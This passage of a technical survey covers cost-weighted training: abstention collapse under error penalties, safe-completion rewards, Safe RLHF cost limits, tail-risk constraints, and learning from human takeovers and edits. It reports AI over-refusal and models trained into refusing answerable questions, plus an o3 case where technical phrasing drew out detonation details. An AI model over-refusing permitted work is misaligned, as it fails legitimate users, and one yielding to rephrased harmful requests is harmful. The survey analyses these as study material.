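| 1 | 87.3% | 87.6% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 13.2% | 8.2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 81.8% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 4.0 |
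| 10 | 42.7% | 62.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 54.7% | 34.4% | 18.6 |

At λ = 10, the two models gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the RLCR model withheld many more correct ones. Its stated confidence seems too coarse for such a strict threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, so the model rarely stated a confidence between those values. When the threshold rose from 0.83 to 0.91, the model withheld another 41% of its answers.

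Part of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. At λ = 10, the RLCR model scores 0.17 per problem with the theoretical threshold of 0.91, but would score 0.23 with a threshold of 0.83. Developers could find a better threshold by trying several on reviewed cases, as Ling and Sheng recommend for any poorly calibrated model. The penalty-trained model would still lead by about 12 points per 100 problems. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest it does better because it has to learn only one decision, whereas the RLCR model has to learn accurate confidence for every possible threshold.

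The comparison favours penalty training for a company that has one fixed, high penalty and can afford to train a model for it. But it covers only one RLCR model and one set of mathematics problems. The RLCR reward also weighted correctness and calibration equally, which Che and colleagues advise against. A single model that reports its confidence can also serve users with different error costs, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues mostly failed to train one model to handle several stated penalties.

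### Why some penalty-trained models don't collapse

The success of these penalty-trained models is compatible with the collapse theory, because most of them probably didn't meet its first condition. On MATH, the model trained without a penalty was right 88.5% of the time. That is above the thresholds for λ = 1, 2 and 5 (at most 83%), so answering everything would still earn points on average. Answering everything would lose points only at λ = 10, where the threshold is 91%. Abstention jumped to 34% at that penalty and varied most during training. But these accuracies come from the end of training, and the models may have been less accurate at the start, when a collapse would begin.

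The logic puzzle results also fit the theory. The model trained without a penalty was right about 84% of the time, well below the 95% threshold at λ = 20, where the model stopped answering altogether. At λ = 10, the model abstained temporarily but recovered by step 300, while the larger trivia run took about 6,000 steps. The puzzle model may have recovered faster because it reasoned before deciding whether to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues had switched off the KL term for the puzzles, so its fading can't explain the collapse at λ = 20. This is consistent with the theory, in which the losses from answering drive the collapse and the KL term merely fails to stop it. The researchers also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their penalties kept their assigned size.

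TruthRL and TIAR avoid the normalization problem by using λ = 1, which is also the penalty that normalization produces when answers are rare, so the threshold stays at 0.5. Che and colleagues add that carefully selecting questions, or supplying relevant documents with them, may keep average accuracy above that threshold.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model abstain during training and adds a Brier penalty based on the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, so a confident error is penalized more than a hesitant one. The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses to the same question. An abstention receives a reward of 0.31 if one sampled answer is right and three are wrong, and a penalty of 0.31 if three are right and one is wrong. This discourages the model from refusing questions it knows. Average calibration error fell by 30.8% across two models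 and three sets of questions. But when every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them, so training could still get stuck if a model stopped answering.

The average reward rises during a collapse, so a rising reward can't rule one out. To check for a collapse, developers can set aside questions that the model reliably answered before training and track how many it still answers. If it answers fewer of them but still gets them right when made to respond, training has reduced its willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

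## Grading unsafe outputs by severity

A fixed error penalty is the same for every wrong answer. Much safety training is just as coarse, because it only distinguishes safe outputs from unsafe ones. A severity score instead rates how harmful an output is. Developers can build this score into the reward, limit its average, or limit its worst values. These methods treat rare catastrophes very differently.

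### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this approach was brittle. o3 fully answered a prompt that asked in technical language for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely, but refused a blunter prompt for the same details.

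Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the output instead of the request. Fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response then gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

h × s

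A response gets s = 1 if it fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, s = 0 if its violation is severe or definite, and a value in between if its violation is borderline and low-severity. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Multiplying h by s gives rewards of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview.

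Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
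|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by 33% in the controlled comparison and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The remaining unsafe responses were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons and other biological risks, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction.

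The share of failures that are severe could also fall because a model makes more mild ones, and the safe-completion model did fail slightly more often on malicious requests about illicit activity. But the 33% drop in clearly unsafe ratings was measured across all responses, so severe failures themselves seem to have become rarer. It is less clear that the graded score caused this, because the controlled experiment also changed the fine-tuning examples and the reward for helpfulness. Repeating the training with a yes-or-no safety score would isolate the graded score's effect.

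Multiplying the scores also limits the penalty for a violation. Once s reaches 0, helping someone steal a bicycle and helping someone make a pathogen both earn 0, the same as a harmless but useless answer. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 but a probability p of being a severe violation, while a safe overview earns 0.6. The detailed answer earns 1 − p on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is below 40%, for both the bicycle and the pathogen. The model then acts as though a violation were only 1.5 times as bad as needless caution.

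To lower that threshold to 1%, the developer would have to give the violation a reward of −39:

(1 − 0.01) × 1 + 0.01 × (−39) = 0.6

This corresponds to a cost ratio of 99 to 1. A product of two scores between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so a developer who wants such a ratio for catastrophic outputs needs a different formula or a separate safeguard.

### Limiting the average cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) keep helpfulness and harm separate until the last stage of training. Their raters compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. Raters agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

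The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model, which should score harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below 0. The language model then learns to maximize its average reward R while keeping its average cost C at or below a limit τ. Training does this by maximizing

R − μ(C − τ)

where μ is a multiplier that changes during training. It rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. In the later rounds, if μ was 1 and the average cost was 2 above the limit, one update would raise μ by about 8%. If μ was 0.1, the same excess would raise it by less than 1%, so a multiplier that has fallen very low takes a long time to recover.

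The limit implies a price for harm. At the best policy for a given μ, no small change can increase R − μC. A change that adds a small amount of cost, ΔC, can therefore add at most μ × ΔC to the reward. If R*(τ) is the highest average reward possible under the limit, then

dR*/dτ = μ

The multiplier is the amount of helpfulness the model gives up to avoid one more unit of harm. For example, a model might receive three equally common kinds of request, for which a cautious answer always has a cost of 0.

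| Request | Extra reward for a detailed answer | Cost of a detailed answer | Extra reward per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

With a harm limit of 1, the best policy gives detailed answers to all A requests and two-thirds of B requests. Any further harm would come first from B, so the penalty per unit of harm is 2. Raising the limit to 2 allows detailed answers to all A and B requests and a third of C requests, and the penalty falls to 0.5.

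The value of μ also depends on the mix of requests. If the developer keeps the limit at 1 but adds enough harmless requests to double the dataset, the policy can again give detailed answers to all of A and B and a third of C. μ falls from 2 to 0.5, even though every answer is as harmful as before. A developer who knows the true cost of each error can avoid this by fixing μ and letting the average cost vary. A limit is more useful when the developer can say how much harm is tolerable but not how heavily to weigh each unit of it.

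In Dai and colleagues' system, very safe answers can also offset dangerous ones. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which meets the limit of 0 used in the first round but not the limit of −3 used in the next two. The scores also don't measure harm directly. If the cost model learned only from the safety labels, a score of 5 would mean a 99.3% chance that raters call an answer harmful, and a score of 10 would mean a 99.995% chance, not twice as much harm. The comparisons add some information about severity, but, as in other Bradley-Terry models, the score gaps reflect how consistently raters agree.

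After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new data, including prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would have the same best policy. The advantage therefore probably comes from finding a good weight automatically, or from the way the weight changes during training.

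Developers can also set the penalty for unsafe outputs after training. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against this penalty while the model generates its answer. This is similar to adjusting a classifier after training it.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that a changing multiplier makes training unstable and keeps costs within the limit only on average over the course of training. They replace it with a fixed penalty k that applies only above the limit:

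R − k × max(C − τ, 0)

In the example with three kinds of request and a limit of 1, harm below the limit carries no penalty. Any k above 2 makes the model stop at the limit, because the next unit of harm adds only 2 points of reward.

Their guarantee has a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and a policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its score is then below R_max − kε, which is at most 0 if k is at least R_max/ε. Any policy within the limit scores at least 0, so the best policy can't exceed the limit by more than ε. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, k would have to be at least 100. The theorem as stated also allows rewards as low as −R_max, and k must then be twice as large for the argument to work.

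In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate penalty by experiment rather than calculating it from R_max. With k = 30, every response stayed within the safety limit, but many safe and useful answers became less helpful. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, as they acknowledge, so a model can meet it and still produce a few dangerous answers among many harmless ones.

They also object to learning harm from comparisons. If two answers are both safe but one is slightly less so, each comparison pushes the less safe answer's cost up, possibly past 0, where it counts as unsafe. In their example, the safer answer has a cost of −0.9, and the other answer's cost rises above 0 once comparisons outnumber safety labels by about two to one, which happens with five answers per prompt. However, the example holds the safer answer's cost fixed. If training could lower it to −5, the comparisons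 would barely push up the other answer's cost and both could stay below 0, so the mistake isn't inevitable.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They then tested each change separately, and human reviewers judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
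| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points and the classifier alone raised it by 11.3, but together they raised it by 29.6. The test prompts came from the same curated collection as the classifier's training examples, so the gain may be smaller on other prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that the new classifier ignores severity. Its average score is roughly the expected share of unsafe answers, however harmful each one is.

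### Rare disasters behind an average

Suppose every answer from one model has a cost of 1. For another model, 999 out of every 1,000 answers have a cost of 0 and the remaining one has a cost of 1,000. The average cost is 1 for both models, so they both pass or both fail any limit on the average.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can distinguish the two models because it averages only the worst cases. At the 99% level, it is the average cost of the worst 1% of answers. The first model's CVaR is 1. The second model's is 100, because a tenth of its worst 1% of answers have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of 0.

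As with TAP, giving the worst cases extra weight counts some harm twice if the costs already measure that harm in full. The extra weight can still be worth using because some harms are irreversible, and because a cost model trained on comparisons may score a catastrophe only slightly above an ordinary violation.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from first-order stochastic dominance. If each model's answers are sorted from lowest to highest cost, the new model dominates the original when its cost is no higher at any position. In the example above, neither model dominates, because the second model is better at 99.9% of positions and much worse at the rest.

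Strict dominance is hard to train for, so RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement instead. With Q(q) for the cost at position q and w(q) for the weight on that position, the measure is

∫ w(q) × max(Q_original(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq

Equal weights give the average cost. CVaR at the 99% level gives positions in the worst 1% a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 0.

This measure counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose training replaces the model whose answers all cost 1 with the one that causes rare disasters. Under the CVaR weights, nine-tenths of the worst 1% improve by 1 point, so the measure is 0.9. The change would satisfy a constraint requiring an improvement of at least 0.9, even though the CVaR rises from 1 to 100. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees the intended reduction in risk if no position gets worse. They report that deteriorations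 typically approach zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't ensure this.

They tested several weightings on a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model scored as safe. It also shows how an AI judge compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Training | Scored safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
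|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The versions that put more weight on the worst cases did somewhat better, though many of the HarmBench differences were small compared with the variation across three training runs. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in its worst cases, and its answers were less often the more helpful ones. That trade-off may make sense for a medical assistant but not for a general chatbot.

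Estimating these worst cases takes a lot of data. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the CVaR at the 99% level depends on only the ten worst, and a disaster that happens once in 100,000 answers will usually be missing.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything never gives a dangerous answer, but it fails everyone with a legitimate question. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is the false positive in the cost matrix. Harm penalties don't directly penalize it. The model only loses the helpfulness reward it could have earned, and the size of that loss depends on how the reward model scores refusals.

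A cost model that mistakes safe answers for unsafe ones encourages over-refusal. Pandit and colleagues tested two cost models on 1,000 labelled answers. Safe RLHF's cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A version of their own classifier, trained on the same data, missed 8 unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones. They attribute many of Safe RLHF's false alarms to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which can also appear in good refusals.

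The new classifier makes far fewer mistakes than the older model but can still do more harm. It produces 400 fewer false alarms and 8 more misses, so it does less harm only if a miss is less than 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the new classifier's total harm is 8 × 99 + 22 = 814, compared with 422 for the older model. A developer could probably get a total below both figures by lowering the new classifier's threshold.

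The size of the gap is also uncertain. The older model was right on only 57.8% of these answers, but Dai and colleagues reported 84.5% to 95.6% for their cost models. A different version, test set or cut-off might explain part of the difference.

Benchmarks for over-refusal also assign relative weights to errors. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues scored models on it with 70% of the weight on the harmless prompts and 30% on the harmful ones. Each mistake on a harmless prompt therefore counts for 0.7/250, or 0.0028, and each mistake on a harmful prompt for 0.3/200, or 0.0015, so a false alarm counts nearly twice as much as a miss. Few developers of safety systems would choose this ratio, but the new classifier would also lead at many others, since it scored 0.91 to 0.96 and the older model scored 0.07 to 0.32.

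### A penalty sweep in therapy training

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. An AI judge rated each conversation on nine therapy skills, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. It also flagged four kinds of violation: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a patient's difficulty with daily life. The reward was the sum of the skill scores minus a fixed penalty for each violation.

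| Training | Average violation rate | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Penalty of 0 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

When trained without a penalty, the model became much more skilled by the judge's ratings but slightly more dangerous. Its rate of failing to address crises was 0.70, compared with 0.10 with the penalty. Clinicians who rated 20 conversations per condition found a smaller but still substantial improvement with the penalty, from 0.38 to 0.20.

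Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 made training unstable. Huang and colleagues report that these penalties often made rewards negative early on, but negative rewards shouldn't matter by themselves, because GRPO compares each conversation with others in its group. More likely, training became unstable because the violation flags began to outweigh differences in skill when GRPO ranked the conversations, and many of them were wrong.

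The researchers therefore chose 0.1 because training worked at that level, not because it matched the harm. Under the published formula, failing to respond to a suicidal patient is penalized as much as scoring 0.6 points lower on one skill's original 0-to-6 scale. Even this small penalty greatly reduced violations, probably because the model rarely had to give up much skill to address a crisis.

The judge's mistakes make the effective penalty smaller still. In conversations with expert labels, it flagged 21 of 26 real failures to address a risk of self-harm or harm to others, but also 31 of 71 conversations without such a failure. A real failure therefore raises the chance of a flag from 44% to 81%. With a penalty of 0.1, the average difference in reward is

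0.1 × (0.81 − 0.44) = 0.037

The false flags also encourage the model to bring up self-harm with patients who show no sign of risk. Huang and colleagues accept them because a missed violation is much more harmful. That makes sense for a screening tool whose flags a clinician reviews, but in training each false flag lowers the reward for a conversation that may have been good.

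## Learning from corrections and interventions

A severity score needs someone to judge how bad an output was, whereas people who supervise a robot or edit a draft give feedback by dealing with its mistakes themselves. If a driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car, the log records when they took over, how they steered, and when they left the car alone, none of which a three-star rating for the whole trip would show. The log also gives some evidence of how serious the mistake was, since a person who steps in presumably thought it was worth the trouble of stopping.

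### When every disagreement counts the same

Imitation learning trains a policy, here the program that picks a robot's next action, to copy an expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains on recordings of the expert at work. These cover only situations the expert got into, so if the expert never drifted towards the kerb, they don't show how to steer a car back. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give an upper bound of T²ε on the extra cost over T steps, where ε is the error rate on the expert's recordings and each step costs at most 1. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which equals the cost of failing at every step.

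Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. It adds the answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. The loss is

E[1 if π(s) ≠ π\*(s), otherwise 0]

where s is a situation the learner reached, π(s) is its action and π\*(s) is the expert's. The limit on the extra cost falls to about uTε, with ε now measured in the learner's own situations. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when the expert can quickly put any mistake right, and very large on a cliff road.

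Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, replaced the count of disagreements with their cost. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in situation s and then handing control to the expert. Their method, AggreVaTe, minimizes the average of Q\*(s, π(s)). Subtracting the cost of the expert's own action doesn't change which action is best in a given situation, and gives the extra cost of each error:

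E[Q\*(s, π(s)) − Q\*(s, π\*(s))]

Suppose a delivery car passes a motorway exit and a cliff bend on every trip. Taking the wrong exit adds 5 minutes, because the expert can turn round. Leaving the road at the bend is as bad as a 10,000-minute delay. The table compares two policies over 1,000 trips.

| | Wrong exits | Crashes | Disagreements (DAgger) | Extra minutes (AggreVaTe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
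| Policy A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Policy B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100,050 |

Policy B has the lower loss under DAgger, and policy A has the lower loss under AggreVaTe. The crash may even make the expert easier to copy. Ross and Bagnell point out that an expert whose car has gone over the edge just keeps going straight, so the learner has no more chances to differ from it. As with small classifiers, the costs matter when some mistakes are unavoidable. If a policy could copy the expert perfectly, both losses would be zero.

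AggreVaTe collects the costs by letting the learner drive until a random moment, trying one action, then handing control to the expert and recording the total cost from then on. Each run gives one example. At the cliff bend, this would mean testing the fatal action, so developers would need a simulator or the expert's estimate of the cost. Ross and Bagnell think even a crude estimate could help.

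AggreVaTe also calculates costs as if an expert will finish the task. If the expert needs 10 minutes on a cliff road and 20 on a safer one, AggreVaTe assigns the safer road a cost 10 minutes higher and so trains the learner to take the cliff road. But if the learner would crash there on one trip in 100, and a crash counts as 10,000 minutes, its real expected cost on that road is about 110 minutes, far more than the expert's 10. Ross and Bagnell describe this failure.

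### Reading costs from the moment of takeover

Labelling every situation is tiring, so HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, lets a person watch and take over whenever they choose. It trains only on what the person did while in control, so a car learns how to recover from a skid but not how to avoid one.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also used the timing. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, treats the robot's actions as good enough until shortly before a takeover and as bad from then on. It learns a cost score C(s, a) with a threshold B, using the losses

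good enough: max(0, C(s, a) − B)

bad: max(0, B − C(s, a))

A further loss makes the expert's action score lower than the alternatives.

In a test on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn, behaviour cloning still hit obstacles after 1,680 expert samples. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 samples and Expert Intervention Learning after 311, so using the timing of interventions didn't save the expert any work here, although it did in simulation. But it made the driving smoother. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, and its car weaved. On a measure of jerky steering, the final policies scored 0.0217 with HG-DAgger and 0.0135 with Expert Intervention Learning, compared with 0.0114 for the human.

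These losses separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, but they can't measure how bad an unacceptable action is. Once an action's score is above B, its loss is zero, whether the action would have scraped a kerb or killed a pedestrian.

Other methods use takeovers to weight the training data. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), the idea was that people step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as fitting a part into a hole, so those moments deserve more weight. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refined this in a system called Sirius. It sorts every step into demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human interventions, and the 15 robot actions before an intervention, which take about two seconds. Each step gets the weight

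w = P\*(class)/P(class)

where P is the class's share of the data and P\* the share that the developers want it to have. They set P\* to 50% for interventions and 0 for the actions just before them, and left the share of demonstrations unchanged.

Suppose 20% of the steps are demonstrations, 10% are interventions, 5% come just before interventions, and 65% are ordinary robot actions. An intervention step then has a weight of 5 and an ordinary step has a weight of 0.46, a ratio of about 11 to 1. If the robot improves, so that interventions fall to 5% of steps and the steps just before them to 2.5%, the ratio rises to about 24 to 1, even though no error has become more harmful. The rule bases weights on rarity, much as KTO's recommended weights do. It also gives the same weight to an intervention that saves a dropped screw as to one that stops the arm from hitting someone.

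Liu and colleagues report that their method for teaching skills achieved success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. Performance peaked when interventions made up 50% of the total weight and fell when their share was higher or lower. Each task had a single human operator, and each real-robot result comes from one training run and 32 trials.

*ARMADA* (2025), a successor that also detects failures automatically, cut the share of time under human control by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, it needed more human control in the first round, so there was more to reduce.

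### What makes people step in

Most simulations of human supervisors assume that people react to a bad action. In *RLIF* (2023), for example, the simulated expert usually steps in when its own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set amount. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks for about 200,000 steps in total. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good at takeovers as at other times. Takeovers came after stretches in which the robot had stopped getting closer to success.

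The timing of a human takeover may reflect the person's impatience more than danger. A robot that circles harmlessly for ten seconds can prompt a takeover, while a single quick, risky movement may not. Developers who blame the last action before a takeover would often penalize the wrong action.

The corrections were also imperfect. The robot's final policy often chose a different action with at least as high a value as the human's, perhaps because the person grasped an object from the left and the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Q-OIL therefore gives the robot a small bonus for corrected steps instead of forcing it to copy them. It keeps the bonus out of the estimate of future rewards, because otherwise the robot would learn to repeat the behaviour that got it corrected.

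With a pretrained two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. In a coffee-pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% for the best competing method. These tests are small, but they support treating a correction as a hint about where to explore rather than as the right answer.

The moments before a takeover are still informative. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a model trained to decide when a robot needs help. It reports that a version trained on the states during corrections never activated in 10 unsupervised runs, because the robot never reached such states on its own. A version trained on the states just before corrections activated in all 10, but it caught only 17 of 36 new corrections in a task that involved inserting a marker.

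Supervisors can also step in before the robot acts. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the supervisor sees a preview of the robot's planned movement overlaid on the room and can take over before the robot carries it out. Training then compares the cancelled plan with the human's movement and treats the human's as better. This creates a training example without letting the robot make the mistake, such as hitting a glass.

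### Inferring an objective from a push

A correction can also show what the person cares about. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a mug so high that the mug would break if it fell. A person pushes the robot's arm down. An ordinary robot returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing.

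Their robot instead scores paths by features such as height above the table, with a weight θ on each. It estimates the path that the person wanted from the push and updates the weights:

θ_new = θ + α[Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path)]

where Φ adds up each feature along a path and α sets the size of the update. Suppose the weight on height is −0.5, the planned path has a total height of 12, the wanted path has 8, and α is 0.1. The new weight is −0.5 + 0.1 × (8 − 12) = −0.9, so the robot now avoids height more strongly and stays low for the rest of the task.

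In a study with 10 participants and three household tasks, people used significantly less force and spent less time correcting this robot than one that returned to its old path. They rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but found it no more predictable. The researchers chose the objectives and showed them to the participants, and the robot already knew which features mattered, which it wouldn't in homes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier work on pushes that none of the robot's known features can explain. In that work, the robot gives less weight to corrections that fit its current hypotheses badly.

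The update depends on how far the person moves the arm. A small push away from a hot stove could therefore change the weights less than a large one that corrects an untidy path. The robot uses the learned weight as its cost, even though that weight may have little to do with the injury the person wanted to prevent.

### Edits to a language model's text

Users of writing assistants often correct the drafts they get. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on these edits. Developers can train the model to reproduce the edited text, treat the edited version as the winner of a comparison with the original, or treat the amount of editing as a cost to minimize.

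They tested the first two on emails and summaries, with a language model playing the user. A "strong" user fixed everything that broke their hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "bullet points". A "weak" user fixed only some of these problems. After training, every model handled 200 requests from a strong user. The table shows the average share of the draft that was edited, so lower is better.

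| Training | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

In experiments without human users, training a model to copy weakly edited summaries achieved almost nothing. The edited text still contained every flaw the user hadn't bothered to fix, and the model learned to reproduce them. Training on comparisons between the original and edited versions suffers less from this, because flaws that appear in both largely cancel out. But when the edits were strong, comparisons did worse than no training, so neither method is safe by itself. Trying all three trained models on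 the user and shifting to whichever needed the least editing gave the smallest worst-case gap, narrowly ahead of combining the losses.

The amount of editing measures how much work the user did, but it is a poor measure of how harmful the error was. Both this measure and the ordinary loss on edited text give far more weight to a rewritten introduction than to a corrected dose.

The timing of corrections also matters for language models. In *PIVOT* (2026), a stronger model corrects a weaker one on logic puzzles. Letting the weaker model write 512 tokens before the correction, instead of starting with the stronger model's text, raised average accuracy from 14.8% to 19.3% on Minesweeper and from 45.9% to 50.7% on Survo, a number puzzle. This fits DAgger's argument for teaching in situations that the learner creates. Waiting until 2,048 tokens lowered the Minesweeper score to 12.5%, possibly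 because the attempt could no longer be corrected by then.

### Why a missing correction doesn't mean a harmless error

All of these methods have to interpret silence. Suppose a supervisor believes that an error has a probability q of causing a harm H, and that stepping in takes an effort e, measured on the same scale. A sensible supervisor who notices the error steps in when

q × H > e

A correction therefore shows that the expected harm of an error seemed larger than the effort of stepping in. When there is no correction, the harm may have seemed smaller, or nobody may have noticed the error. If stepping in takes effort equivalent to 5 minutes, an error with an expected harm of 4 minutes never appears in the data, even if it happens a thousand times. Errors with expected harms of 20 minutes and 20,000 minutes each appear as one correction. If the supervisor gets tired and the effort rises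 to 15 minutes, the 10-minute errors also disappear from the data, though they do as much damage as before.

Inattention can even reverse the order of two costs. Suppose a misread dose does a harm of 50 and reviewers correct it 20% of the time, while a missing allergy note does a harm of 20 and they correct it 90% of the time. A learner that records the full harm of every corrected error and nothing for the rest would put the average costs at

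0.2 × 50 = 10 and 0.9 × 20 = 18

The less harmful error looks almost twice as costly because it is easier to see.

How much reassurance silence gives depends on the supervisor. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful and a the share of harmful actions that the supervisor corrects. If the supervisor never corrects a harmless action, the chance that an uncorrected action is harmful is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + 1 − p]

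With p = 10%, the probability that an action is harmful when the supervisor doesn't intervene is 1.1% if the supervisor catches 90% of harmful actions, 5.3% if they catch half and 8.2% if they catch a fifth. At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the decision threshold is 1%, so even the best of these supervisors leaves too much risk to treat silence as approval. Expert Intervention Learning nevertheless treats silence as approval. The update of Bajcsy and colleagues avoids this, because without a push the wanted and planned paths are identical and the weights stay the same. But the weights also stay the same when an attentive person is satisfied, so nothing is learned from that person's approval.

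When an operator corrects a robot late, training discards the wrong actions. Sirius gives zero weight to the 15 actions before a takeover because its operator reacted in about two seconds. If a tired operator takes four seconds, the mistake lies about 30 actions back. The robot then learns to imitate the mistake as ordinary behaviour, and training discards the harmless actions that followed it.

People also differ in when they step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices took over significantly earlier than experienced operators, who waited until closer to the point of failure. The timing differed more between scenarios than between groups. If novices supervise one task and experts another, the novices' task may appear to have the costlier errors.

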